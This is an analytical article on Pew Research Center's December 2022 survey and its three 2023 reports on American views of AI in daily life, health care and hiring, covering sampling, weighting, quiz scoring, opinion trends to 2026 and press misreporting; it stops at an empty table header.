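# Pew Research Center's early 2023 reports on AI in daily life, health care and hiring

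## The December 2022 survey behind all three reports

Between February and April 2023, Pew Research Center published three reports on American opinion about artificial intelligence (AI), one each on its use in daily life, in health care, and in hiring and evaluating workers. Pew is a nonpartisan US research organization that runs opinion polls and takes no policy positions. Its parent organization and main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit. All three reports use the same survey, which 11,004 US adults answered online from 12 to 18 December 2022.

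The first report, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), came out on 15 February 2023. It found that 38% of adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 15% felt more excited than concerned. The second, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini, Spencer and Funk, 2023), followed on 22 February. Its title states the main finding, which concerns health care providers. The third, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson, McClain, Vogels and Gelles-Watnick, 2023), came out on 20 April. It found that 71% of adults opposed employers using AI to make a final hiring decision and 7% were in favor.

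Two Pew teams shared the questionnaire. Funk directed the Science and Society team, which wrote the February reports, and Rainie directed the Internet and Technology team, which wrote the April one. The split shows in the toplines, Pew's published lists of exact question wordings with the overall result for each answer. The 15 February topline is labeled "Science" and includes a note that Pew was holding other questions for later release. The April topline is labeled "Internet & Science".

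The same people answered the questions behind all three reports, so the reports are not independent evidence for one another's findings. If the sample included too many people who are wary of technology, that would skew the results on chatbots, doctors and employers.

### The timing and the definition of AI

Pew began fieldwork on 12 December 2022, 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It invited only 60 people that day, all known for answering quickly, and sent the remaining invitations on 13 December. The survey closed on 18 December. Pew published the reports two to four months later, and public discussion of AI changed a lot in between. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March.

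Of the three reports, only the April one opens with ChatGPT, citing the program's "rapid rise" and the debates that followed. Its results come from the same December 2022 survey as those in the February reports, though a reader in April 2023 could easily have taken them for a reaction to those debates. Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace*, a trade-press article published the same day as the report, pointed out that the fieldwork began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut and well before GPT-4.

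The survey's wording also makes these opinions harder to date. Before the first question about AI, respondents read that it "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with "recognizing speech or pictures" as the examples. That describes software that identifies things, and doesn't mention writing text, holding a conversation or producing images. Pew had used nearly the same sentence in a November 2021 survey, before ChatGPT was released. Keeping it made the two surveys easier to compare, but it meant describing AI as people knew it in 2021.

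Before the workplace questions, respondents read that employers can use AI to "collect and analyze data, make decisions and complete tasks", and that some already use it in hiring, in evaluations or to do jobs that people used to do. This second description is broader than the first, but it also leaves out writing and conversation. Pew covered programs that generate text or art in a separate short post on 22 February. Some respondents had surely heard of ChatGPT by mid-December and had it in mind anyway, but it is impossible to tell from the answers how many.

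### How Pew recruited and weighted the sample

The respondents all belonged to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited US adults who answer Pew's surveys online. This survey was Wave 119 of the panel, which the research company Ipsos managed at the time.

Since August 2018, Pew has recruited panel members by mail. It writes to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address list and asks one randomly chosen adult in each to complete an online survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. In 2020 and 2021, Pew also sent households that had not replied a paper questionnaire, $5 and a stamped return envelope. It later mailed some of those who returned the questionnaire another $10 and an invitation to join. The postal list covers as much as 98% of the population by one estimate, and in the low 90s by others.

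The reports' short descriptions of the method mention only this recruitment by address. But the panel began in 2014 with people recruited by telephone, and Pew added more of them in 2015 and 2017. By Kennedy and colleagues' recruitment counts, 2,819 of the 12,448 active panelists in December 2022, or 23%, had been recruited by telephone. Both methods start from a random draw, whereas many online polls let anyone volunteer.

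Panelists complete the survey online, in English or Spanish. Pew gives those without home internet a tablet and a wireless connection, and pays respondents $5 to $20 per survey, depending on how hard their group is to reach. Pew invited all 12,448 active panelists to take Wave 119. Of these, 11,004 completed the survey, 1,134 never logged on, 298 logged on but did not finish, and four answered too late. Pew removed eight more respondents for careless answering, such as always choosing the first option.

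A sample like this does not look like the country until the researchers weight it. Only 930 respondents, about 8%, were under 30, an age group that makes up roughly a fifth of US adults. A young respondent's answers therefore have to count for more than twice as much as the average respondent's. Pew's procedure has three main steps:

1. Each panelist gets a starting weight that reflects the chance of selection in the original recruitment.
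2. Pew adjusts the weights of the whole panel until it matches the adult population on a list of characteristics, and then does the same again for those who answered the survey.
3. Pew trims the most extreme weights, at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so that no single respondent counts for too much.

Pew weights the sample on characteristics including age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, volunteering, voter registration, party, religion and how often people use the internet. Government surveys supply most of the targets. For party, religion and internet use, Pew relies on its own National Public Opinion Reference Survey, which people can complete online or on paper. According to slides from the National Academies (2024), that survey had a 32% response rate in 2024, and more than half of the responses came on paper. The internet target is especially useful for a survey about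 AI because people who seldom go online are harder to bring into a web panel and tend to know less about AI. Underweighting them would make the public look better informed than it is.

### The response rate and the margin of error

Pew reports a response rate of 88% among panelists and a cumulative response rate of 4%, which is the share of people originally approached who ended up answering the survey. Kennedy and colleagues give the four figures behind the cumulative rate: 12% of those approached answered a recruitment survey, 71% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, 49% of those who joined were still active in December 2022, and 88% of the active panelists answered Wave 119.

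0.12 × 0.71 × 0.49 × 0.88 ≈ 0.037, or about 4%

Put in terms of people, for every 1,000 adults approached, 120 answered the recruitment survey, 85 agreed to join, 42 stayed active and 37 took part in December. By far the largest loss came at the first step, before anyone had heard of the panel. (The raw counts of people who joined and people still active would give 41% rather than 49% at the third step. Pew has retired some panelists from overrepresented groups, which may account for the difference.)

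The margin of sampling error is a separate matter. It is the range within which a result would be expected to vary because Pew asked a sample and not everyone. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin at the usual 95% level of confidence is widest for a result of 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 11,004) ≈ 0.0093, or about 0.9 percentage points

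Pew's published margin is 1.4 points. The difference comes mostly from the weighting, because a survey is less precise when some answers count several times as much as others. A simple random sample would need only (0.98 / 0.014)² = 4,900 people to have a margin of 1.4 points, fewer than half of the 11,004 Pew surveyed.

The margins of error widen quickly as groups get smaller. The table combines figures from Kennedy and colleagues and from Rainie and colleagues, and its last column shows the result of the same backward calculation for each group.

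| Group | Respondents | Margin (points) | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11,004 | ±1.4 | 4,900 |
| White | 7,220 | ±1.7 | 3,300 |
| Black | 1,447 | ±3.9 | 630 |
| Hispanic | 1,482 | ±4.4 | 500 |
| Asian | 371 | ±7.0 | 200 |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 930 | ±4.3 | 520 |
| Ages 65 and over | 3,367 | ±2.5 | 1,500 |

A result of 50% among Asian adults could thus mean a true figure anywhere from 43% to 57%. The 371 Asian adults surveyed were mostly English speakers, and Pew warns that they may not represent Asian adults as a whole. Comparisons between groups have a larger margin of error because both figures are uncertain. For a gap between the youngest and the oldest adults, the two margins combine to √(4.3² + 2.5²), or about 5 points.

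Pew now gets more precision from each interview. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey for which Pew invited 4,069 selected panelists instead of the whole panel. The 3,488 who responded gave a margin of error of 1.8 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 3,000 would give.

### What a 4% response rate says about bias

No margin of sampling error covers the possibility that the people who answer differ from the people who don't. A cumulative response rate of 4% leaves a great deal of room for that, but the rate alone cannot show whether it happened. The error in a result is roughly

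(1 − response rate) × (share among respondents − share among nonrespondents)

Suppose 40% of respondents worry about some use of AI, but only 35% of nonrespondents do. The survey would overstate the worry by 4.8 percentage points with a 4% response rate, and by 2.5 points with a 50% response rate. If the two groups feel the same, the error is zero at either rate. Weighting removes the part of the gap that comes from age, education, party and the other characteristics on Pew's list. It doesn't remove any difference that remains between respondents and nonrespondents who share all those characteristics.

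Research on falling response rates is fairly reassuring. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) examined 776 surveys from four cross-national projects between 1999 and 2020 and found that response rates fell without a matching rise in nonresponse bias. Those surveys generally had far higher response rates than an American online panel, though, which limits how far the finding applies to one. Pew Research Center likewise called the response rate "an unreliable indicator of bias" in a 2017 study of its own telephone polls, which had response rates of about 9%. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), a study of the Verian Public Voice panel, is more cautious, warning that low recruitment rates and later dropout together expose online panels to potentially large biases.

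A better check is to ask a panel questions whose true answers are known from other sources. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, published in September 2023, did this with surveys from the summer of 2021. Pew's researchers put the same questions to three randomly recruited panels, one of them the American Trends Panel, and to three samples of online volunteers. They compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government sources, on subjects such as work, health and family. The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the volunteer samples by 5.8. Pew was testing its own panel and did not say which of the three it was, but all three had similar average errors, between 2.3 and 3.0 points.

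All three also overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for voter registration and volunteering. People who join survey panels are evidently more engaged in public life than other people, and the weights do not fully correct for this. If engaged people also follow technology news more closely, Wave 119 probably somewhat overstates Americans' familiarity with AI. It is harder to guess whether it would overstate or understate their worry about AI.

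The broadest recent review reports a less favorable figure than Pew's own test. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) pooled 1,897 comparisons with benchmarks from 44 studies and found an average relative bias of 23%. Relative bias is the error as a percentage of the true value, so if the true share is 20%, a relative bias of 23% puts the estimate off by 4.6 points. A few very large errors pull the average up, and the median was 12%. Small shares also inflate the measure, since an estimate of 7% where the truth is 5% is off by only 2 points but has a relative bias of 40%. The review and Pew's own test therefore disagree less than they seem to. Of the variation in bias, 94% was between questions within the same study, so a panel's good average doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. Highly sensitive questions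 had the largest bias.

There is no benchmark for opinions about AI, because no official count exists of how many Americans are worried about it. It is sensible to allow for a few points of error beyond the published margin. That makes no difference to a result like 71% against 7%, but it could mean that a narrow majority is not a majority. Changes over time are somewhat more reliable, because a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next cancels out when Pew repeats a question. However, the panel has changed slightly since 2022. The cumulative response rate had fallen to 3% by June 2026, and the research company SSRS now conducts the panel's surveys and interviews a few people by telephone, 101 out of 3,592 in one survey described by Pew Research Center (2026).

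## The February report on AI in daily life

Pew's report of 15 February 2023 combined a new quiz on everyday uses of AI with a question about how people feel about AI, which Pew had first asked in 2021. Pew has repeated that question every year since, and it has become a standard measure of American opinion on AI.

### The six-question quiz

Pew told respondents that it wanted to know what people know about AI "off the top of their head", and then gave them six multiple-choice questions. Each had one correct answer, three wrong ones and a "not sure" option. For email, respondents had to pick which of these uses AI:

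- marking an email as read once the user has opened it (5% chose this)
- letting the user schedule an email to go out later (13%)
- categorizing an email as spam (51%, the correct answer)
- sorting emails by time and date (4%)
- not sure (27%)

This was the hardest of the six questions. More people recognized AI in fitness trackers that analyze exercise and sleep (68%), chatbots that answer customers' questions (65%), product recommendations based on earlier purchases (64%), security cameras that send an alert about an unrecognized person at the door (62%) and playlist recommendations (57%). On average, people answered 3.7 of the six questions correctly. Kennedy and colleagues classed the 30% who answered all six correctly as having high awareness, the 38% with three to five correct answers as medium, and the 31% with two or fewer as low.

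Across the six questions, the average adult chose "not sure" more often (1.3 times) than a wrong answer (1.0 times).

| Group | All six correct | Two or fewer correct | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 53% | 14% | 4.7 |
| College graduate | 46% | 15% | 4.6 |
| Some college | 28% | 27% | 3.8 |
| High school or less | 14% | 51% | 2.7 |
| Upper income | 52% | 15% | 4.7 |
| Middle income | 33% | 26% | 3.9 |
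| Lower income | 15% | 48% | 2.8 |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 35% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 38% | 25% | 4.1 |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 29% | 31% | 3.6 |
| Ages 65 and over | 18% | 44% | 3.0 |
| Men | 38% | 26% | 4.0 |
| Women | 23% | 37% | 3.3 |

Scores differed most by education and income, which go together, and the report does not separate their effects. Adults in their 30s and 40s did at least as well as those under 30, and scores dropped only after 50, although Kennedy and colleagues describe younger adults as more aware. The age gap was widest on chatbots, which 75% of adults under 30 and 45% of those 65 and over identified correctly. Republicans and Democrats had almost the same mean score.

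Women answered an average of 0.7 fewer questions correctly than men, perhaps partly because they guessed less. They chose "not sure" more often on every question, a pattern that Kennedy and colleagues say also appears in research on scientific and political knowledge. A blind guess among four answers is right a quarter of the time, while "not sure" always scores zero. For this alone to produce the gap, women would have to choose "not sure" on nearly three more questions than men. The overall average of 1.3 "not sure" answers per person is too low for that, so blind guessing can explain only part of the gap. Guessing could explain more if many of the women who chose "not sure" half knew the answer and would have guessed better than chance.

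### What people said about their own familiarity with AI

Before the quiz, Pew asked respondents how much they had heard or read about AI, and 26% said a lot, 59% a little and 15% nothing at all. Pew also asked how often they thought they interacted with AI, and 44% said less than several times a week. That is hard to believe, since spam filters alone would bring most email users into contact with AI every day. Even among respondents who later answered all six quiz questions correctly, 25% had said they interacted with AI less than several times a week, compared with 63% of the low-awareness group. The answers seem to reflect how often people notice AI, or think of something as AI, more than how often they use it.

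Most adults who had heard a lot about AI still failed to recognize all the uses in the survey. In that group, 47% answered every question correctly, compared with 29% of those who had heard a little and 4% of those who had heard nothing. About 12% of all adults (0.26 × 0.47) had both heard a lot and answered everything correctly. Later writers sometimes conflate the two measures. *Validating an Instrument for Teachers' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024), for instance, cites Pew for the claim that a third of adults reported extensive knowledge of AI and could identify all the uses in the survey.

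### How Pew tested the scale

Adding up the quiz's six answers makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing. One check is Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 for most tests and is higher when people who get one question right also tend to get the others right. The quiz had an alpha of 0.83, which implies an average correlation of about 0.45 between pairs of questions. Dropping any single question did not raise alpha. A high alpha doesn't identify what the questions have in common. It could be knowledge of AI, but general education or a readiness to guess would also make the answers correlate.

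Pew also fitted a two-parameter item response model, a common tool in educational testing. It gives the probability that a respondent answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's awareness, with 0 as the average and 1 as one standard deviation above it. The difficulty b is the level of awareness at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises with awareness around b.

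The playlist question has a = 3.48 and b = −0.19. For an average respondent and for one a unit above average, the model gives:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−3.48 × 0.19)) ≈ 0.66

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−3.48 × 1.19)) ≈ 0.98

The spam question has a = 2.14 and b = −0.02, and the same two respondents have these chances:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.14 × 0.02)) ≈ 0.51

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.14 × 1.02)) ≈ 0.90

The next table extends the calculation to other levels of awareness. Its last column adds up the probabilities for all six questions.

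| Awareness (θ) | Playlist question | Spam question | Expected score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | under 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| −1 | 6% | 11% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 66% | 51% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 5.8 |
| 2 | over 99% | 99% | 6.0 |

The expected score rises by 3.3 between one unit below average and the average, but by only 1.5 over the next unit and 0.2 over the one after that. This is because all six questions have a negative difficulty, from −0.57 for fitness trackers to −0.02 for spam. An average respondent has at least an even chance of answering each one correctly, and none is hard for a well-informed respondent.

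Kennedy and colleagues note that the scale is most informative about people with slightly below-average awareness, at about θ = −0.35, and much less informative about people with high awareness. The 30% who got full marks could include both AI engineers and people with only a rough idea of the subject, and their scores don't distinguish them.

### Problems with the answer key

Pew counted some products as AI that can work without it. A customer service chatbot can follow a fixed script that matches keywords to stored replies, and a spam filter can run on blocked addresses and handwritten rules. Such versions don't learn, but the survey described AI as "designed to learn", so a respondent who applied that definition strictly could reasonably have answered "not sure".

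Probably few did. Respondents only had to pick the most likely of four answers, and the alternatives included Bluetooth speakers and mouth thermometers. This format probably raised scores more than the answer key lowered them. Someone who had never thought about how spam filters work could still notice that spotting spam is the only one of the four email functions that takes any judgment. Some correct answers therefore reflect a general sense of what AI is rather than knowledge that a particular product uses it.

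Because the quiz allowed only one answer per question, it also could not identify people who overestimate how many technologies use AI. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) describes a survey that let respondents mark any number of applications as using AI. About half marked facial recognition, recommendations and search engines, but 32.6% also marked calculators and 26.3% text editors. Some of Pew's top scorers might also have marked calculators or text editors if they had been given that option.

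Quizzes of this kind also go out of date. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* warns, about a different multiple-choice test, that developments in AI may make questions about its typical uses obsolete. Pew's chatbot question would almost certainly be easier now. By February 2026 about half of US adults used AI chatbots, and roughly one in four did so daily, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A higher score would therefore not necessarily mean that people had become better at spotting AI in less obvious places.

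### More concerned than excited

Before the quiz, Pew also asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made respondents feel. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited, 15% were more excited than concerned, and 46% felt both equally. Concern outweighed excitement at every level of awareness, but the gap was smaller among those who answered every quiz question correctly (31% to 21%) than among those with low awareness (42% to 12%).

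The trade news site Science & Enterprise (2023) opened its summary by reporting that more Americans felt concern than enthusiasm. This was accurate, although the largest group chose neither. The site also reported that awareness had not changed since the previous year. Pew could not have known this, because its comparison with 2021 covered only concern and excitement.

In November 2021, the figures were 37% concerned, 18% excited and 45% both. Pew used slightly different wording then, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defining them in the question itself. It still treats all the readings as one series, shown here from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

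| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Concern barely changed in the first year, then rose 14 points in under eight months, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. As it rose, the middle group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5.

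December 2022 became the baseline for the rise because it was the last reading before the jump and the first with the current wording. It also came soon enough after ChatGPT's release to serve as an approximate "before" measurement. Pew made the comparison in August 2023, in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, and the press repeated it. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, Alec Tyson, who co-wrote the February report, called such a movement in eight months "a notable shift in public opinion". Fox News's *Increasing number of Americans say they are more concerned than excited* (Shaw, 2023) also compared the new 52% with the 38% of 2022. Pew took no reading in between, so the jump cannot be tied to any particular event of early 2023 from this series.

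Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. Growing awareness of AI doesn't explain the overall increase. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 33%, but this group had been less worried than others. If concern at each level of familiarity had stayed the same, the overall figure would have slipped to about 37%.

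Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, offered TechNewsWorld another explanation. He argued that the meaning of "AI" had changed, and that people answering in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". His argument has some merit. The polling company YouGov asked Americans what they think of first when they think of AI, and no answer came close to a majority: 20% chose robotic automation, 13% text-generation tools and 10% customer support chatbots. Concern could have risen because people came to dislike the same technology more, or because the word now brought a more worrying one to mind. Pew's question does not distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, the public had become more negative about what it calls AI.

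The steady total since 2023 hides movement in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published in August 2026, breaks the series down by age:

| More concerned than excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
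| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In December 2022, adults under 30 were the least concerned age group. By June 2026, a majority of them were more concerned than excited, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 had fallen 12 points from its 2023 level. The margins of error for single age groups are several points, but both changes are too large and steady to be just sampling error.

Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mostly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), but the two were level by 2025. In 2026, 56% of Democrats were mostly concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans.

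The middle option has a large effect on these results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares Pew's latest result with four other surveys of randomly sampled adults, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, more than five people were concerned for every one who was excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good, well under two to one. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people who choose Pew's middle answer have a fairly positive view of AI.

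### The companion piece on text and art

The quiz had no questions about programs that generate text or images. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* (2023), a short post of 22 February, included them among nine uses of AI, most of them in medicine and science. Each respondent answered questions about only some of the nine. A random half of the sample (5,511 people) answered questions about AI that writes news articles, and the other half (5,493) answered questions about AI that produces images from keywords.

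A third of the first group had heard at least a little about AI-written news. Of these, 16% called it a major advance for the news media, 28% a minor advance and 45% not an advance at all. Image generation was better known, at 44%, and 31% of those who had heard of it called it a major advance for the visual arts and 39% a minor one. By comparison, 59% of those who had heard of using AI to predict protein structures called that a major advance, and 54% said the same of using it to develop crops that resist drought and heat.

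These percentages leave out everyone who had not heard of the use in question. Pew Research Center's topline also gives answers from everyone in each half-sample. Only 10% called AI-written news a major advance, 20% said the same of AI images, and more than a third were unsure in each case. The piece connects the news question with ChatGPT, but respondents were judging whether AI-written articles were good for journalism, not chatbots in general.

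*What Americans Want From AI*, in the newsletter of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, covered the piece and observed that the best-known uses were not the best liked. Pew's figures support this. Across the nine uses, the correlation between the share of people who had heard of a use and the share of those people who called it a major advance is only about 0.07. The newsletter concluded that developers should respond to what people want, but also show them a future "they may not yet envision".

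## The February report on AI in health care

A week after the quiz results, Pew published its findings on AI in medicine. The best-known is that 60% of adults would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI.

### The question behind the 60%

"How would you feel if your health care provider relied on AI," the question began, and it went on, "to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments for your medical care?" Respondents had four answers to choose from:

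- very comfortable (7%)
- somewhat comfortable (32%)
- somewhat uncomfortable (37%)
- very uncomfortable (23%)

The 60% is the sum of the last two figures. Most people (69%) chose one of the two "somewhat" answers, so feelings were mostly mild. But strong discomfort was more than three times as common as strong comfort.

The question had no "not sure" option, and only 1% of respondents skipped it. Many of those who answered probably had no settled view. When Pew offered "not sure" in questions about whether particular medical tools were an advance, between 30% and 47% chose it.

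Discomfort was more common among women (66%) than men (54%), and among people with lower incomes (63%) than those with upper incomes (51%). Age made less difference, as 56% of adults under 30 and 64% of those 65 and over were uncomfortable.

### What people expected AI to change

Pew also asked whether using AI for diagnosis and treatment would make various things better or worse. These are the results from Tyson and colleagues:

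| | Better | Worse | Not much difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health outcomes | 38% | 33% | 27% |
| Number of mistakes by providers | 40% | 27% | 31% |
| Fair treatment of all races and ethnicities | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| Quality of care "for people like you" | 31% | 30% | 38% |
| Security of health records | 22% | 37% | 39% |
| Patients' relationship with their provider | 13% | 57% | 29% |

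The patient's relationship with the provider was the only area where a majority expected AI to do harm. More adults expected AI to improve patients' outcomes than to worsen them, and more expected it to reduce mistakes than to increase them. Since 60% were uncomfortable and 33% expected worse outcomes, at least 27% of adults were uncomfortable without expecting patients' health to suffer. Pew did not ask people why they were uncomfortable, so the survey can't show how much the fear of losing personal contact mattered.

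Pew also asked which of two mistakes worried people more. Three-quarters chose providers moving too fast, "before fully understanding the risks for patients", and 23% chose providers moving too slowly and missing chances to improve patients' health. Respondents had to pick one and could not answer that the pace was about right, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. People can also be comfortable with AI and still worry about haste. Since 39% were comfortable and 75% worried more about speed, at least 14% of adults must have been both.

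### Four medical tools

The report then covers four specific tools. Pew randomly split the sample in half, and each half judged two of the tools after reading a short description of each. One half read about AI that learns from images to detect skin cancer, and about chatbots that people text about their feelings "without the involvement of a human". The other half read about AI that helps decide how much pain medication patients get after major surgery, and about robots that can perform parts of an operation "on their own".

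| Tool | Had heard at least a little | Would want it | Would not want it | Of these, "definitely" not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 22% | 65% | 33% | 10% |
| Surgical robots | 59% | 40% | 59% | 22% |
| Pain medication advice | 22% | 31% | 67% | 27% |
| Mental health chatbots | 31% | 20% | 79% | 38% |

Pew randomly chose which tools each respondent judged, so comparisons between the two halves of the sample are fair. The gaps in the table are much larger than sampling error.

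Mental health chatbots were unpopular, and many people wanted to limit others' use of them too. Only 23% thought they should be available to people whether or not they were seeing a therapist, while 46% would restrict them to people who were, and 28% would not make them available at all. Postgraduates were more open than people with a high school education or less to skin cancer screening (74% against 57%) and surgical robots (49% against 31%), but slightly less open to the chatbots (16% against 23%).

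### Why most people accepted one of the tools

Most adults were uncomfortable with AI in their care generally, but nearly two-thirds wanted it in their skin cancer screening. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference. The general question asked about a provider who "relied on" AI, which suggests that the doctor defers to it. The skin cancer question asked about AI "to be used in" screening, so respondents could assume that a doctor would still check the result.

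Wording can't be the main explanation, though. Pew also asked whether people would want surgical robots "to be used", and most said no. In a later Pew survey, from June 2026, 60% were again uncomfortable with AI in their own care. The *Appendix* to the report on that survey (Pasquini 2026) describes the question as how people would feel if their doctor "used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments". The comparison is loose, because the surveys were three and a half years apart and the new question had a "not sure" option, but the share who were uncomfortable was no lower with the softer verb.

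The kind of task probably matters more. A person can confirm a screening result with a test, whereas a surgical robot acts directly on the body. People also saw a clearer benefit in screening, with 55% thinking AI would make skin cancer diagnoses more accurate but only 26% thinking it would improve treatment for pain.

The pain medication result shows that people can reject AI in their care even when a human stays involved. Pew told respondents that AI would only "help decide" the dose, yet two-thirds did not want it. Pew also told them that these programs are meant to limit the abuse of pain medications, which a patient facing surgery could easily take to mean less pain relief. An experiment that varied the task and the wording separately could test these explanations, but Pew's survey did not include one.

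### Racial bias in medicine

Pew asked whether bias and unfair treatment based on patients' race or ethnicity was a problem in medicine. Thirty-five percent called it a major problem, 35% called it a minor one, and 28% said it was not a problem. Of the 70% who saw a problem, 51% thought more use of AI would reduce it, 15% thought AI would make it worse, and 33% expected no change.

The report emphasizes these figures, but Pew asked all respondents about AI and bias. Among all adults, 44% expected AI to improve things, 13% expected it to make them worse and 40% expected no change. Optimists outnumber pessimists by more than three to one in both groups. But they are a majority only among people who see bias as a problem, so it would be wrong to report that half of Americans expect AI to reduce bias in medicine.

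Black and White adults differed in their expectations. Among those who saw a problem, 54% of White adults thought AI would help and 12% thought it would make things worse, compared with 40% and 25% of Black adults. The two groups also have different bases, since 89% of Black adults saw a problem and only 64% of White adults did. Multiplying the figures gives each answer as a share of the whole group:

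| | See a problem and expect AI to improve it | See a problem and expect AI to worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults | 0.89 × 40% ≈ 36% | 0.89 × 25% ≈ 22% |
| White adults | 0.64 × 54% ≈ 35% | 0.64 × 12% ≈ 8% |

The hopeful group is thus about equally large among Black and White adults, but the share who see bias in medicine and expect AI to add to it is nearly three times as high among Black adults.

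Pew asked half the sample to explain their answers in their own words. Of those who saw a problem with bias and expected AI to help, 36% said that AI is more neutral or consistent than people. Of those who expected it to do harm, 28% said that AI reflects human bias or learns from biased data. Of those who expected no change, 28% gave much the same reason, so people with similar views about the source of AI's bias differed on whether it would do harm. Black adults were somewhat less likely than White adults to want AI in their skin cancer screening (57% against 65%), and Tyson and colleagues note that experts have questioned how accurate such systems are on darker skin.

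### Familiarity and comfort

Half of those who had heard a lot about AI were comfortable with a provider relying on it, compared with 37% of those who had heard a little and 28% of those who had heard nothing. The pattern was similar for each of the four tools.

| Would want the tool | Had heard of it | Had not heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 75% | 62% |
| Surgical robots | 50% | 24% |
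| Pain medication advice | 47% | 27% |
| Mental health chatbots | 28% | 16% |

These figures do not show that learning about AI makes people comfortable with it, because people who like new technology are more likely to read about it. Gender, education and income could also explain the link. Men, graduates and people with high incomes did better on Pew's AI quiz and were also more comfortable with AI in their care. The report does not adjust for these differences.

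Familiarity also doesn't explain which tools people wanted. Most people did not want surgical robots, by far the best known of the four, but most wanted skin cancer screening, which few had heard of. Even if hearing about AI caused all of the difference in comfort, a country where everyone had heard a lot would still be split 50–50.

### How the press covered the report

Most coverage led with the 60% figure. Christensen's CNN story, *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds*, quoted Alec Tyson, the report's lead author, who put the discomfort down partly to unfamiliarity. He said people were still getting to know the technology, and their own health was a personal and high-stakes setting for it. He added that Pew's earlier surveys had found good support for AI as "just a piece of the process" and less for AI as "the final decision-maker".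 This distinction between AI's roles fits the results for the four tools better than unfamiliarity does.

The Hill's *Majority in new poll would be uncomfortable with health care provider* (2023) linked the findings to the national debate over ChatGPT, although most of that debate came after the survey.

Several outlets misreported figures from the survey. Christensen reported that 65% thought AI could make skin cancer diagnoses more accurate, but the correct figure was 55%, and 65% was the share who would want the tool. The Hill gave 37% instead of 27% for those who expected no difference in outcomes, which made the three answers add up to 108%. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, reversed the figures for mental health chatbots, printing 79% in favor and 20% opposed in a sentence about how strong the opposition was.

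The finding on racial bias was reported more accurately. Medical Economics and Advisory Board's *How Americans feel about AI in healthcare, in 5 charts* (2023), a summary for health care managers, both correctly stated which respondents the finding covered. Christensen described the same group as people who "understand that this kind of bias exists", which treats their opinion as knowledge.

### Doctors' use of AI: opinion in 2026

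Pew returned to the subject in June 2026 with a survey of 3,488 adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that overall views had changed little since 2022. In the new survey, 37% expected AI to improve patients' health outcomes and 36% expected it to worsen them, compared with 38% and 33% in 2022. Respondents answered before Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), which reported that its system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

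The share comfortable with a doctor using AI fell from 39% to 30%, but 10% now chose "not sure", so the two figures are not directly comparable. The breakdown by age is more revealing:

| Age | Uncomfortable, 2022 | Uncomfortable, 2026 | Comfortable, 2022 | Comfortable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
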